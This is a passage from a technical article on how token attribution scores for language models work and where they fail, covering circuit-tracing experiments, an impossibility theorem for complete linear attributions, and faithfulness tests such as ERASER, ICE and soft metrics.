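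Token scores would probably be high for "Dallas" and "capital" in either case. But "Texas" is not in the prompt, so it cannot receive a token score. Adding the word to the prompt would give it a score, but the model could then take the state's name from the prompt instead of inferring it.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate step by training a more interpretable network to imitate the model's MLPs. This network has 30 million "features", units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. The connections between features suggested that the Dallas features activated the Texas features, and that the Texas and "capital" features together promoted "Austin".

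Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals, but the features that prepare the model to name a capital were largely unaffected. When they suppressed those features instead, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The input tokens were the same as in the original Dallas prompt, so the change in the answer must have come from the change in the model's internal state.

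This is strong evidence that the model uses an internal representation of the state to find the capital, but it does not rule out memorization. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, and they conclude that this shortcut coexists with the two-step route through Texas. They found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. Their published examples are successes, and they estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

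*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a model that accepts images. The researchers showed the model a Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When they changed the components that represented the country but kept the flag and the question the same, it answered "Athens, Attica". The same type of intervention failed on a question about the code of the airport serving the capital.

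Not every model can take two steps internally. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a birth-year question that required first identifying an unnamed person. Most did little better than random guessing, and the ability only began to appear in the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. If a model of this size completes the Dallas sentence correctly, it may well have memorized the answer, and its token scores could look much like those of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

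### What remains hidden

Token scores leave at least five kinds of facts about a mechanism unknown:

- The intermediate variables, which are values the model computes on the way to its answer. Texas is one example, and the position of a + b in the Clock algorithm is another.
- The order of the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traced a two-step question through a trained model and found that the intermediate answer was already clearly present by layer 5, before the second step. A token score covers the whole run from input to output, so it contains no such timing.
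- The components involved. The Clock multiplies in its attention heads and the Pizza takes absolute values in its MLP, but the score of each number combines its effects through all components.
- The algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the final digits 6 and 9 to determine that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. High scores for "36" and "59" would be compatible with both accounts.
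- Backup routes. Suppose that "Dallas" can lead to "Austin" either through Texas or directly, and that each route is sufficient by itself. Replacing "Dallas" in the prompt disables both routes, so its score is the same as if there were only one. Disabling the Texas route inside the model would leave the answer unchanged, and an experimenter would have to disable both to see that the model had been able to use either.

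## What a token score allows one to infer about behaviour

People usually compute token scores to find out how a model would behave if the text were different. The inferences they tend to draw are often reasonable guesses, but none of them follows from the definitions of Shapley values and integrated gradients. They infer from a high score that the model relied on the token, from a positive score that more of the token would raise the output, and from a zero that the token did not matter. They also treat a ranking of the tokens as a list of what to change first.

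### Four common readings

In the earlier example of a film review, any one of three words was enough to raise the logit by 6, and each scored 2. The model relies on all three in the sense that it responds to each when the other two are missing. But deleting only one leaves the logit unchanged, rather than lowering it by 2, because the other two are still there.

Low scores can mislead too, especially when the scored input includes tokens the model generated itself. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", the words "Le chien est" are already part of its input, and they can score higher than "black", which supplies the meaning. For answers to 120 questions, Nguyen found that integrated gradients gave 29% of the total absolute score to tokens the model had just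 generated and 25% to the question. A developer tracing a false statement in a summary might wrongly conclude that the source document had little to do with it, an error Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

The sign of a score is hard to apply to text because a word can't be increased by 10%. The sign has to compare the word's presence with its absence, and even then it may be wrong for a particular deletion, as it was for "bad" in "not bad". In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the comparison as replacing all the scored tokens at once with an end-of-sequence token and measuring the change in the log-probability of a fixed response. A positive score is a token's share of the support that the response loses, and a negative score is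 a share of the opposition. Replacing one token alone may change the log-probability by a different amount than its score, or in the other direction.

A token with a Shapley value of zero can still have a large effect on the output. Suppose "bad" alone gave a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the "not bad" example. Adding "bad" first would lower the probability by 0.3 and adding it after "not" would raise it by 0.3, so its Shapley value would be exactly zero. Yet deleting it from "not bad" would lower the probability from 0.7 to 0.4. It is safer to infer an effect from a nonzero value because, by the null-player property, a token whose exact Shapley value is not zero must change the output in at least one coalition.

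Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs above a small minimum. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. One of their functions has four inputs and returns 0 for (0, 0, 1, 1). Fixing the first two inputs guarantees this result, and so does fixing the second and fourth, but no minimal set includes the third. If absent inputs take random values, however, the third has a Shapley value of 0.083 and the fourth has zero. The third input's score is defensible because the function uses that input in other cases. The fourth input's zero is more of a problem, because flipping the first and fourth inputs together changes the output to 1, although flipping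 either alone does not. Someone who trusted the zero would never test that combination.

This affects rankings as well. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in 61.75% of the Boolean functions it examined. Rankings also depend on the target output. Nguyen scored the same prompts for a generated token's logit, log-probability and probability, and the average rank correlations between the three were only 0.47 to 0.62. Log-probability and probability always rise and fall together, and plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for both, because the gradient of the probability p is p times the gradient of log p. But p changes along the path that integrated gradients follows, so the two targets weight the points on that path differently.

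A ranking also applies to only one model. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking of all the features can then be faithful to every one of these models. A ranking from one model is therefore weak evidence about which words matter for the task.

### The impossibility theorem

Most of these examples depend on interactions between tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores can mislead even without interactions, because the scores depend on the model's output at a reference input that may be far from the actual input.

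Their theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by at most δ from its actual value. This person uses some rule to choose between two candidate behaviors, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output rises". Specificity is the probability that the rule chooses the first behavior when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability that it chooses the second when that is true. Each probability is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

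The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus its average over the reference distribution.
- The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and the reference distribution includes values outside the range of interest.
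- The class of models is rich enough to include functions that follow either candidate behavior within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Reasonably large networks with ReLU units satisfy this.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent replacements meet the first two conditions. Under all four,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5. Always choosing the second behavior gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem means that no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than these ways of guessing. For example, a rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1.

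The proof changes the model only far from the input. Suppose the model has one feature, with an actual value of 0 and a reference value of 2, and we want to know how the output behaves between −1 and 1. By completeness, the feature's score is f(0) − f(2). The output of each model below is linear between 1 and 2.

| Model | Output between −1 and 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
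| A | x (rising) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| B | −x (falling) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| C | x (rising) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

A and B have the same score but respond to the feature in opposite ways, and A and C have opposite scores but behave identically near the input. We can give any behavior near the input any score by choosing the output at 2. For several features, the proof uses models that sum one function per feature, so linearity lets us make the same adjustment for each feature separately.

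The inequality holds because a rule that uses only the score must output "falling" with the same probability h for both A and B. A therefore limits its specificity to 1 − h, and B limits its sensitivity to h. Plain gradients avoid this weakness because the slope at 0 is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can perfectly distinguish sensitive from insensitive features if the range of interest is small enough.

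They give a medical example of reading zero as "no effect". In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria for cancer trials. They concluded that criteria with values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival", a measure of how a treatment changes the risk of death. A trial either applies a criterion or does not, so a theorem about continuous features does not strictly cover this case. The conclusion is still unsafe. A criterion can have a Shapley value of zero because it improves the ratio alongside some criteria and worsens it alongside others, so dropping it from the actual set could change the result.

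### Experiments with trained networks

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the theorem's worst case. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and scored 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed.

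One task, known as recourse, was to tell from a feature's score whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. A rejected loan applicant might want to know this about their income. The other task was to pick out the features to which the output was unusually sensitive, which is part of finding spurious features such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images, where a single pixel rarely matters much by itself. The tasks favor gradients because the tasks concern small changes. The experiments are good evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict the effects of small changes, but they did not test language models or the removal of whole features.

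### How far the theorem applies to language models

Critics can reply that a worst case shows little about ordinary models. A rule that fails on only one network of each kind would still have a worst-case specificity and sensitivity of zero, and training might never produce those networks. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a follows a normal distribution. They prove that the sign of a complete and linear score at x = 1 can disagree with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these functions. For example, x² − x is rising at x = 1, where its value is 0. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the average reference output is 0.75, so the score is −0.75. The result shows that the problem extends beyond a few contrived functions, but it doesn't show how common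 the problem is in trained language models.

Another reply is that the theorem assumes continuous inputs, but there is no word 10% of the way from "France" to "Italy". Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. The proof does not work when each token can only be present or absent. In that case, if tokens do not interact in the model, each token's Shapley value equals the effect of deleting it, so only interactions can make the score misleading.

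Users often want to know how a model would respond if a token were replaced with a different word, but the token's score may not show this. For example, a Shapley method that replaces "France" with a padding token never runs the model with "Italy" in that position. "France" can therefore get the same score in two models that respond to "Italy" in completely different ways.

Nguyen points out a further limit in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many feedforward blocks. A small change in the input can switch the blocks and make the output jump, and gradients miss these jumps. With 200 points on the path, the sum of the integrated gradients scores typically differed from the correct total by 47% of the change in the output. This error fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of blocks fixed. The scores are not complete in such a model, so the theorem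 does not apply to them.

Nguyen found that ordering input tokens by attribution score beat ordering them at random for 91% of generated tokens in a test that removes input tokens from the highest score down, and for 78% in a test that adds them back. This suggests that scores in a trained language model carry information about the effect of removing tokens. But random order is a low standard, and the result does not show that any single score has the right sign or size.

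### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task concretely and then run the model on the inputs that the task is about. To find out whether one feature matters within a range of width δ, a program can try n random values from the range and check whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a feature that matters with probability

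1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect it about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

For text, changing a token and rerunning the model often takes less computation than calculating attribution scores. For example, a developer can test whether a model that screens job applications depends on the applicant's first name by swapping the name and comparing the two outputs. Shapley values would take many more runs to compute and might compare the name with a padding token instead of another name. Scores are more useful when the developer doesn't yet know which of several thousand tokens to test.

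Researchers can also design an attribution method for a defined task. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a method to predict from attention how removing earlier tokens would affect a model's generated text. The scores therefore have a clear meaning, and anyone can check a prediction by removing the tokens.

### Finding evidence and predicting errors

Token scores are fairly good at finding the relevant part of a long prompt. Liang and colleagues hid facts among distracting text, asked the model Qwen3-8B about them, and checked how much of the evidence was in the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. When the answer required two facts, the scoring method DeltaTrace recovered 78% of the evidence, compared with 58% for the best of six other methods. With eight facts it recovered only 25%, though eight facts are also harder to fit into 10% of the tokens. For 41 of 48 questions that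 required combining facts from different sentences, the highest-scoring sentences, limited to 30% of the text, included all the supporting facts. These results support using the scores as a guide to where to look, but they do not show what would happen if someone changed a particular sentence.

Token scores can also help to predict errors. The measure of text reliance that Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built from Shapley values is called LPB, for language prior bias. Its players are the question's tokens and regions of the image, and its value function is

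v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

where p_text is the model's answer distribution without the image, p_S is its distribution when only the players in S are present, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. A positive Shapley value means that a player pulls the answer towards the one the model would give without looking. LPB is the average score of the question's tokens, minus a term that grows when the image regions pull the other way.

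Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine models on 842 questions each about images that contradict common sense. LPB predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.835, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time. The rank correlation between LPB and correctness was −0.568 for all models together and ranged from −0.17 to −0.73 for individual models. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest.

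Part of this success comes from the design of the test. The Shapley values add up to v(N), which is higher the closer the model's final answer is to its text-only answer. On these questions the text-only answer is usually wrong, so a final answer close to it is likely wrong too. Comparing LPB with the plain distance between the two answers would show how much the individual scores add. On two more ordinary sets of questions, LPB's AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 0.631 and 0.640, where 0.5 is chance. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this, because models make errors there for many other reasons. They also warn that a high LPB is appropriate when the text is enough to answer the question, as when it asks about the usual color of stop signs.

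They then used LPB to improve the models. Adding it to the training objective raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, and seven of the eight models improved. This is evidence that discouraging text-only answers helps on such questions, but it does not support the scores of individual tokens, because training treated the whole text as one player and the whole image as the other. In a separate experiment, an automated search for prompt prefixes that lower LPB corrected 30.2% of 374 wrong answers, while a fixed prefix corrected 1.9%. That test covered only questions the model had got wrong, so it does not show how many right answers the new prefixes would make wrong.

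### Diagnosing failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used token scores to investigate why models fail on common benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token in a model's output and for an alternative that would have led the model toward a correct answer. The target output was the wrong token's logit minus the alternative's, which AttnLRP divided among the input tokens. A positive score therefore means that an input token favored the wrong token over the alternative.

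In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score, meaning it counted against the comma, but it did not. In the larger Qwen3-4B, its score was clearly negative. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common one they found.

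Token scores alone revealed a pattern like this in most of the cases analyzed from three benchmarks, which covered instruction following, coding and tasks for AI agents. Tracing the scores through the model's layers still left many failures in mathematics unexplained. For example, a model that had written (1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4 chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and the scores could not show where the calculation went wrong.

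These results apply only to the failures that passed the filters, which were 17% to 41% of the total depending on the benchmark. Most of the others were excluded because no single alternative token would have corrected the answer. Interpreting the scores also took judgment. Two annotators initially agreed on whether the scores explained a failure in 71% of the instruction-following cases but only 47% of the coding cases. After they discussed their criteria, agreement on the coding cases rose to 88%.

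A masking test gives firmer evidence that the highest-scoring tokens are good candidates to edit when trying to avoid a known error. In 60 randomly chosen cases, Tan and colleagues masked tokens in order of their scores until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. AttnLRP needed 1.7 tokens on average and succeeded every time, while plain gradients needed 3.7 and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Success meant only that the model abandoned the wrong token, so the new output could still be wrong, and the test did not compare either method with masking tokens at random.

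Tan and colleagues also scored the instruction-following failures in larger models. The scores were more negative where a larger model had corrected the error, which the researchers take as evidence that it had improved for the right reasons. But a corrected error means that the logit difference has become negative. AttnLRP's scores roughly add up to this difference, so they would tend to become more negative whatever the reason for the improvement.

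## What faithfulness means and how token scores fare when tested

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model does, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) because researchers often confused the two. For example, the keyword classifier described earlier labels "This is not the worst film" as negative because "worst" is on its list. A faithful explanation gives the whole score to "worst" and nothing to "not". Most readers would expect "not" to matter, so they might prefer an unfaithful explanation that gives it some of the score.

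In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) checked whether the two qualities go together. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had highlighted the words that justify each label. Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap between these words and a model's highest-scoring tokens, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. They then correlated this overlap with how well the highest-scoring tokens did in a faithfulness test. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for all three models. With about 400 examples per model, they could reliably have detected a correlation of 0.14, so a weaker one may exist.

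The user study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants judged one attribution method, C-LIME, significantly more faithful than another, L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in automated tests. People's opinions of highlighted text are therefore poor evidence that the highlighting is faithful.

### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues proposed a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The definition is relative to a model, a tolerance ξ, and a set of interventions, such as replacing one token with a mask.

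- Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set to within ξ. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the scores imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- Validity means that training has prepared the model for the inputs that the interventions create.

Two earlier examples show why the set of interventions matters. The scores for "The capital of France is" came from replacing one word at a time, while those for "not bad" were Shapley values.

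| Scores | Intervention | Predicted change | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | replace "France" | −6.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| "The capital of France is" | replace all five words | −8.5 | −7.0 | 1.5 |
| "not bad" | delete "bad" | +0.05 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| "not bad" | delete both words | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

It makes little sense to call an attribution method faithful without naming the interventions it is tested on. Replacement scores exactly match the effect of replacing any single word, but they fail when several words are replaced at once. Shapley values sum exactly to the effect of removing every word, yet can fail to match the effect of removing just one. Butler and colleagues tested another set of interventions, random masking, and found that SHAP scores can predict the outputs worse than a constant guess.

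Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods do not guarantee agreement, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and people usually want to know about large ones. They also argue that SHAP and similar methods do not guarantee validity, because the usual reference inputs to the model are unlike the text it was trained on. Both points are sound, but neither establishes how large the errors are for an ordinary model.

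The definition also covers less than the phrase "what the model actually does" suggests, because both conditions concern only inputs and outputs when the interventions are on tokens. Basu and Chakraborty call this behavioral faithfulness and distinguish it from mechanistic faithfulness, which would require evidence about internal states. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports Jacovi and Goldberg's observation that many faithfulness tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If "reason" refers to the mechanism, the Clock, the Pizza and the lookup table are counterexamples, so a token score can be perfectly faithful in the behavioral sense for all three.

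### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests use two measures from *ERASER* (2020), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues. The tester first selects the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 20%. Let r be this selection, x the full input and f the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

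A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens should weaken the prediction. It should also have low sufficiency, despite the metric's name, because those tokens should support the prediction by themselves.

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.78. The selected tokens are "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only these two words, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, which is good. Suppose that without them, the remaining text, "a witty movie", has a probability of 0.70 (an invented number). Comprehensiveness is then only 0.08, which is a poor score, even though the selected words may well matter to the model, since "witty" could be enough to keep the prediction positive without them. Low comprehensiveness can therefore reflect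 redundancy in the text instead of a fault in the attribution scores.

Both measures also depend on how many tokens the tester selects. One remedy is to remove tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and plot the fall in the output. The area under this curve summarizes the whole ranking, or as much of it as the tester includes.

### Testing removal scores by removing tokens

These tests are partly circular for methods that compute their scores by removing tokens. This is clearest when only one token is selected, because the selection's comprehensiveness, f(x) − f(x without that token), is also the token's leave-one-out score. No other method can score higher than leave-one-out on this test if both use the same removal operator and target output.

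The circularity is weaker when the test removes more words at once. In the earlier film review, where any one of three words was enough, leave-one-out gives all three a score of zero and might rank them below unimportant words. Shapley values would rank them at the top, and removing all three would lower the logit by 6. A removal test can therefore show that one removal-based method handles redundancy better than another.

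Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this kind of test to compare two Shapley-based methods with two others. L-SHAP computes Shapley values from small groups of neighboring units, and PartitionSHAP, from the standard SHAP library, gives every token in a span the same score. C-LIME fits a linear formula to runs with only a few units missing. The table below shows the area under the removal curve for the first 20% of tokens, where higher is better. The first three datasets are summarization tasks and the last two are question answering.

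| Dataset and model | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP | C-LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.8 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 22.2 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 61.1 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 57.0 | 38.5 | 56.4 | 54.9 |

PartitionSHAP was worst in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model and best in the other, CNN/DM with Flan-UL2. These results don't show that Shapley values work poorly, since L-SHAP, which also uses them, did about as well as C-LIME. PartitionSHAP may have done worse because of how it chose spans, since the other three methods scored sentences, phrases or words identified by a grammar parser. L-SHAP and C-LIME did only slightly better than leave-one-out, which suggests that redundancy and other interactions had only a modest effect on these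 rankings.

Scores generally did best when judged by the same measure of the output used to compute them. However, C-LIME scores based only on text similarity still beat PartitionSHAP when judged by log-probability, so matching the measure does not fully explain the differences in performance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked models to rank the parts of the input themselves. DeepSeek-V3's rankings scored 13.5 on CNN/DM, close to C-LIME's 14.1, but 10.5 on XSUM, where C-LIME scored 12.7.

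All of these comparisons removed text both to compute the scores and to test them. They are good evidence about which units to delete to change the output, but weaker evidence that the output changed because the model lost the information in those units.

### Inputs the model has never seen

When a tester deletes or blanks out words, the model's output may change because the input is malformed as well as because information is missing. Part of the score of 6.0 for "France" could come from the padding token, which never appeared in the middle of a sentence during training. Replacing "of" with the same token lowered the logit by only 0.2, which suggests that padding itself has little effect in this prompt. But it might have a larger effect where the model predicts a noun, so this check can't rule out that padding contributed to the score for "France".

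Basu and Chakraborty found a large effect of this kind in GPT-2, a 2019 model. They used it to classify short film reviews and measured how often the words with the highest attention scores supported the prediction better than random words did. With the same attention scores, the rate was 59.8% when they deleted the remaining words and about 13% when they replaced them with either of two placeholder tokens. They attribute the drop to degenerate outputs.

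Herrewijnen and colleagues list further problems that arise with large language models. A model may keep predicting a sentiment after all the emotional words are removed, because it can rely on what it learned in training. It may refuse to answer a damaged prompt. Even removing a comma can change some answers. They focus mainly on models' explanations of their own answers, but the same problems affect any test that removes tokens.

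The problem is older than large language models. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from images and then trained new networks on the altered images. Because the new networks were trained on images with gaps, any loss of accuracy had to come from the missing information. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random scores. But retraining produces a different model, which may learn to rely on other pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues instead replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Some methods still produced nearly the same picture, so that picture could not have revealed much about what the network had learned.

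A more recent method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model on damaged inputs before the test. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests how faithful the scores would be if the model understood such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how faithful they are for the model in use. Their objection is fair, but testing the unmodified model brings back the problem that damaged inputs are unfamiliar to it.

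Another approach is to replace the token with words that could plausibly stand in its place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by how probable the model finds it given the words before and after the gap. The score is

A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown) ]

For example, suppose only "France", "Italy" and "Spain" could fill the gap in "The capital of … is", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.67 with "France" in the gap and 0.01 with either of the other two, its average probability is 0.142. The score of "France" is log(0.67/0.142), or about 1.55.

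The model now runs mostly on sensible prompts, and a token that it doesn't use gets a score of zero. The drawback is that a token can also score close to zero when the rest of the prompt makes it easy to predict, even if the model relies on it. If the prompt also mentioned the Eiffel Tower, for example, "France" would be by far the most probable word for the gap, so the average would be close to 0.67 and the score close to zero.

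### Comparing scores with random tokens

A fall in the output after the removal of high-scoring tokens means little unless removing other tokens would have done less damage. ICE, which Basu and Chakraborty introduced in March 2026, therefore compares each selection with 50 random selections of the same size. It first computes how much of the prediction the selected tokens preserve:

normalized score retention = [f(r, rest altered) − f(empty)] / [f(x) − f(empty)]

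In the film review example, the probability of a positive label is 0.50 for an empty input. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives a score of (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this score is higher than those of 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%, compared with about 50% by chance.

A high win rate on one text may not be statistically significant. ICE also computes a p-value by adding 1 to the number of random selections that do at least as well as the one being tested, then dividing by 51. If four of the 50 random selections do, the p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Averages over many texts are more informative.

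ICE runs the test with two removal operators. One deletes the words outside the selection, and the other replaces them with tokens from other examples, excluding words that indicate the label. In the illustration, the second operator produces "gorgeous a seductive an", and the probability falls to 0.61, normalized retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were rating short film reviews, rating long ones, judging sentence pairs from e-SNLI and classifying news by topic. They used 500 examples per task and selected the top 20% of tokens by attention or by gradient. They did not test SHAP or any other Shapley-based method on these models, and they left out integrated gradients for the larger ones because it needed too much memory.

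With deletion, the scores did worse than random tokens in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. In some reviews, the gradient was highest for opening words such as "a", and the words that expressed the opinion got low scores. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, so they are hard to tell from chance. The lowest was 29.5%, for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI.

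The removal operator could reverse the verdict. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the results were:

| Scores | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

In the most extreme case, attention appeared slightly better than gradients with deletion but worse than random with replacement. Changing the operator moved five of the 28 combinations that used attention across the 55% threshold above which ICE counts a result as positive evidence. The typical difference on the shorter texts was under two percentage points. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of about 77% with either operator.

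On long reviews, most models had higher win rates with replacement than with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80% of a long review badly damages the text, while replacement preserves its length. They regard replacement as the more natural operator, but it can produce "gorgeous a seductive an", which is hardly more like English than the "gorgeous seductive" that deletion leaves. When the two operators disagree, we can't tell from the test which is right, so their advice to treat the gap as uncertainty seems sensible.

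The wording of the prompt mattered even more for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, which had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three versions of the instructions. The model's accuracy was between 31% and 34% on this three-label task, so it was probably guessing. Faithfulness is hard to interpret when the prediction barely depends on the text.

Smaller tests of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, included integrated gradients and LIME. Integrated gradients beat random tokens significantly on 0% of examples in all five datasets. LIME did so on 11.4% of the short reviews and 0% of examples elsewhere. Plain gradients did best on the long reviews, at 57.4%. The zeros may exaggerate the failure, because with 100 random selections per example, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 examples together, at least 50 of them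 would need that value before any could count as significant.

Basu and Chakraborty also used ICE to check comprehensiveness, one of the older measures. In a separate experiment, the explanations were sentences from the written reasoning of ten large models. ICE and comprehensiveness alone gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 settings. In 49 of those 53, comprehensiveness was high, but the chosen sentences did no better than random ones under ICE. Removing almost any part of the reasoning damaged the output, so high comprehensiveness did not show that the explanation had picked the right part.

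### Scores that keep more words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the tokens. Soft metrics, which Zhao and Shan applied to generative language models in 2024, use the sizes of the scores as well. They treat each score as a probability between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, the program keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. To test comprehensiveness, it removes each token with that probability instead. It then measures how far the distribution over next tokens has moved:

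Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

Here Δ₀ is the distance between the original distribution and the one for an all-zero input. Δ_keep and Δ_remove are the corresponding distances when the program keeps or removes tokens according to their scores. Higher values are better for both measures.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) pointed out that this test is biased toward methods with larger scores. The expected number of tokens that the program keeps is the sum of the scores, so larger scores mean that it keeps more of the text. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but the program keeps 0.84 tokens on average with the first and 1.4 with the second. The second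 method will therefore usually preserve more of the output, whether or not its scores are more faithful.

The bias was large enough that random scores ranked second among the eight methods on long film reviews with a Llama model. They kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first, keeping 62 words with a Soft-NS of 0.138. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.089.

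Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a target π. In the example, α = 0.5 turns the first method's scores into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which are the same as the second method's. Both methods then keep the same expected number of tokens and get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

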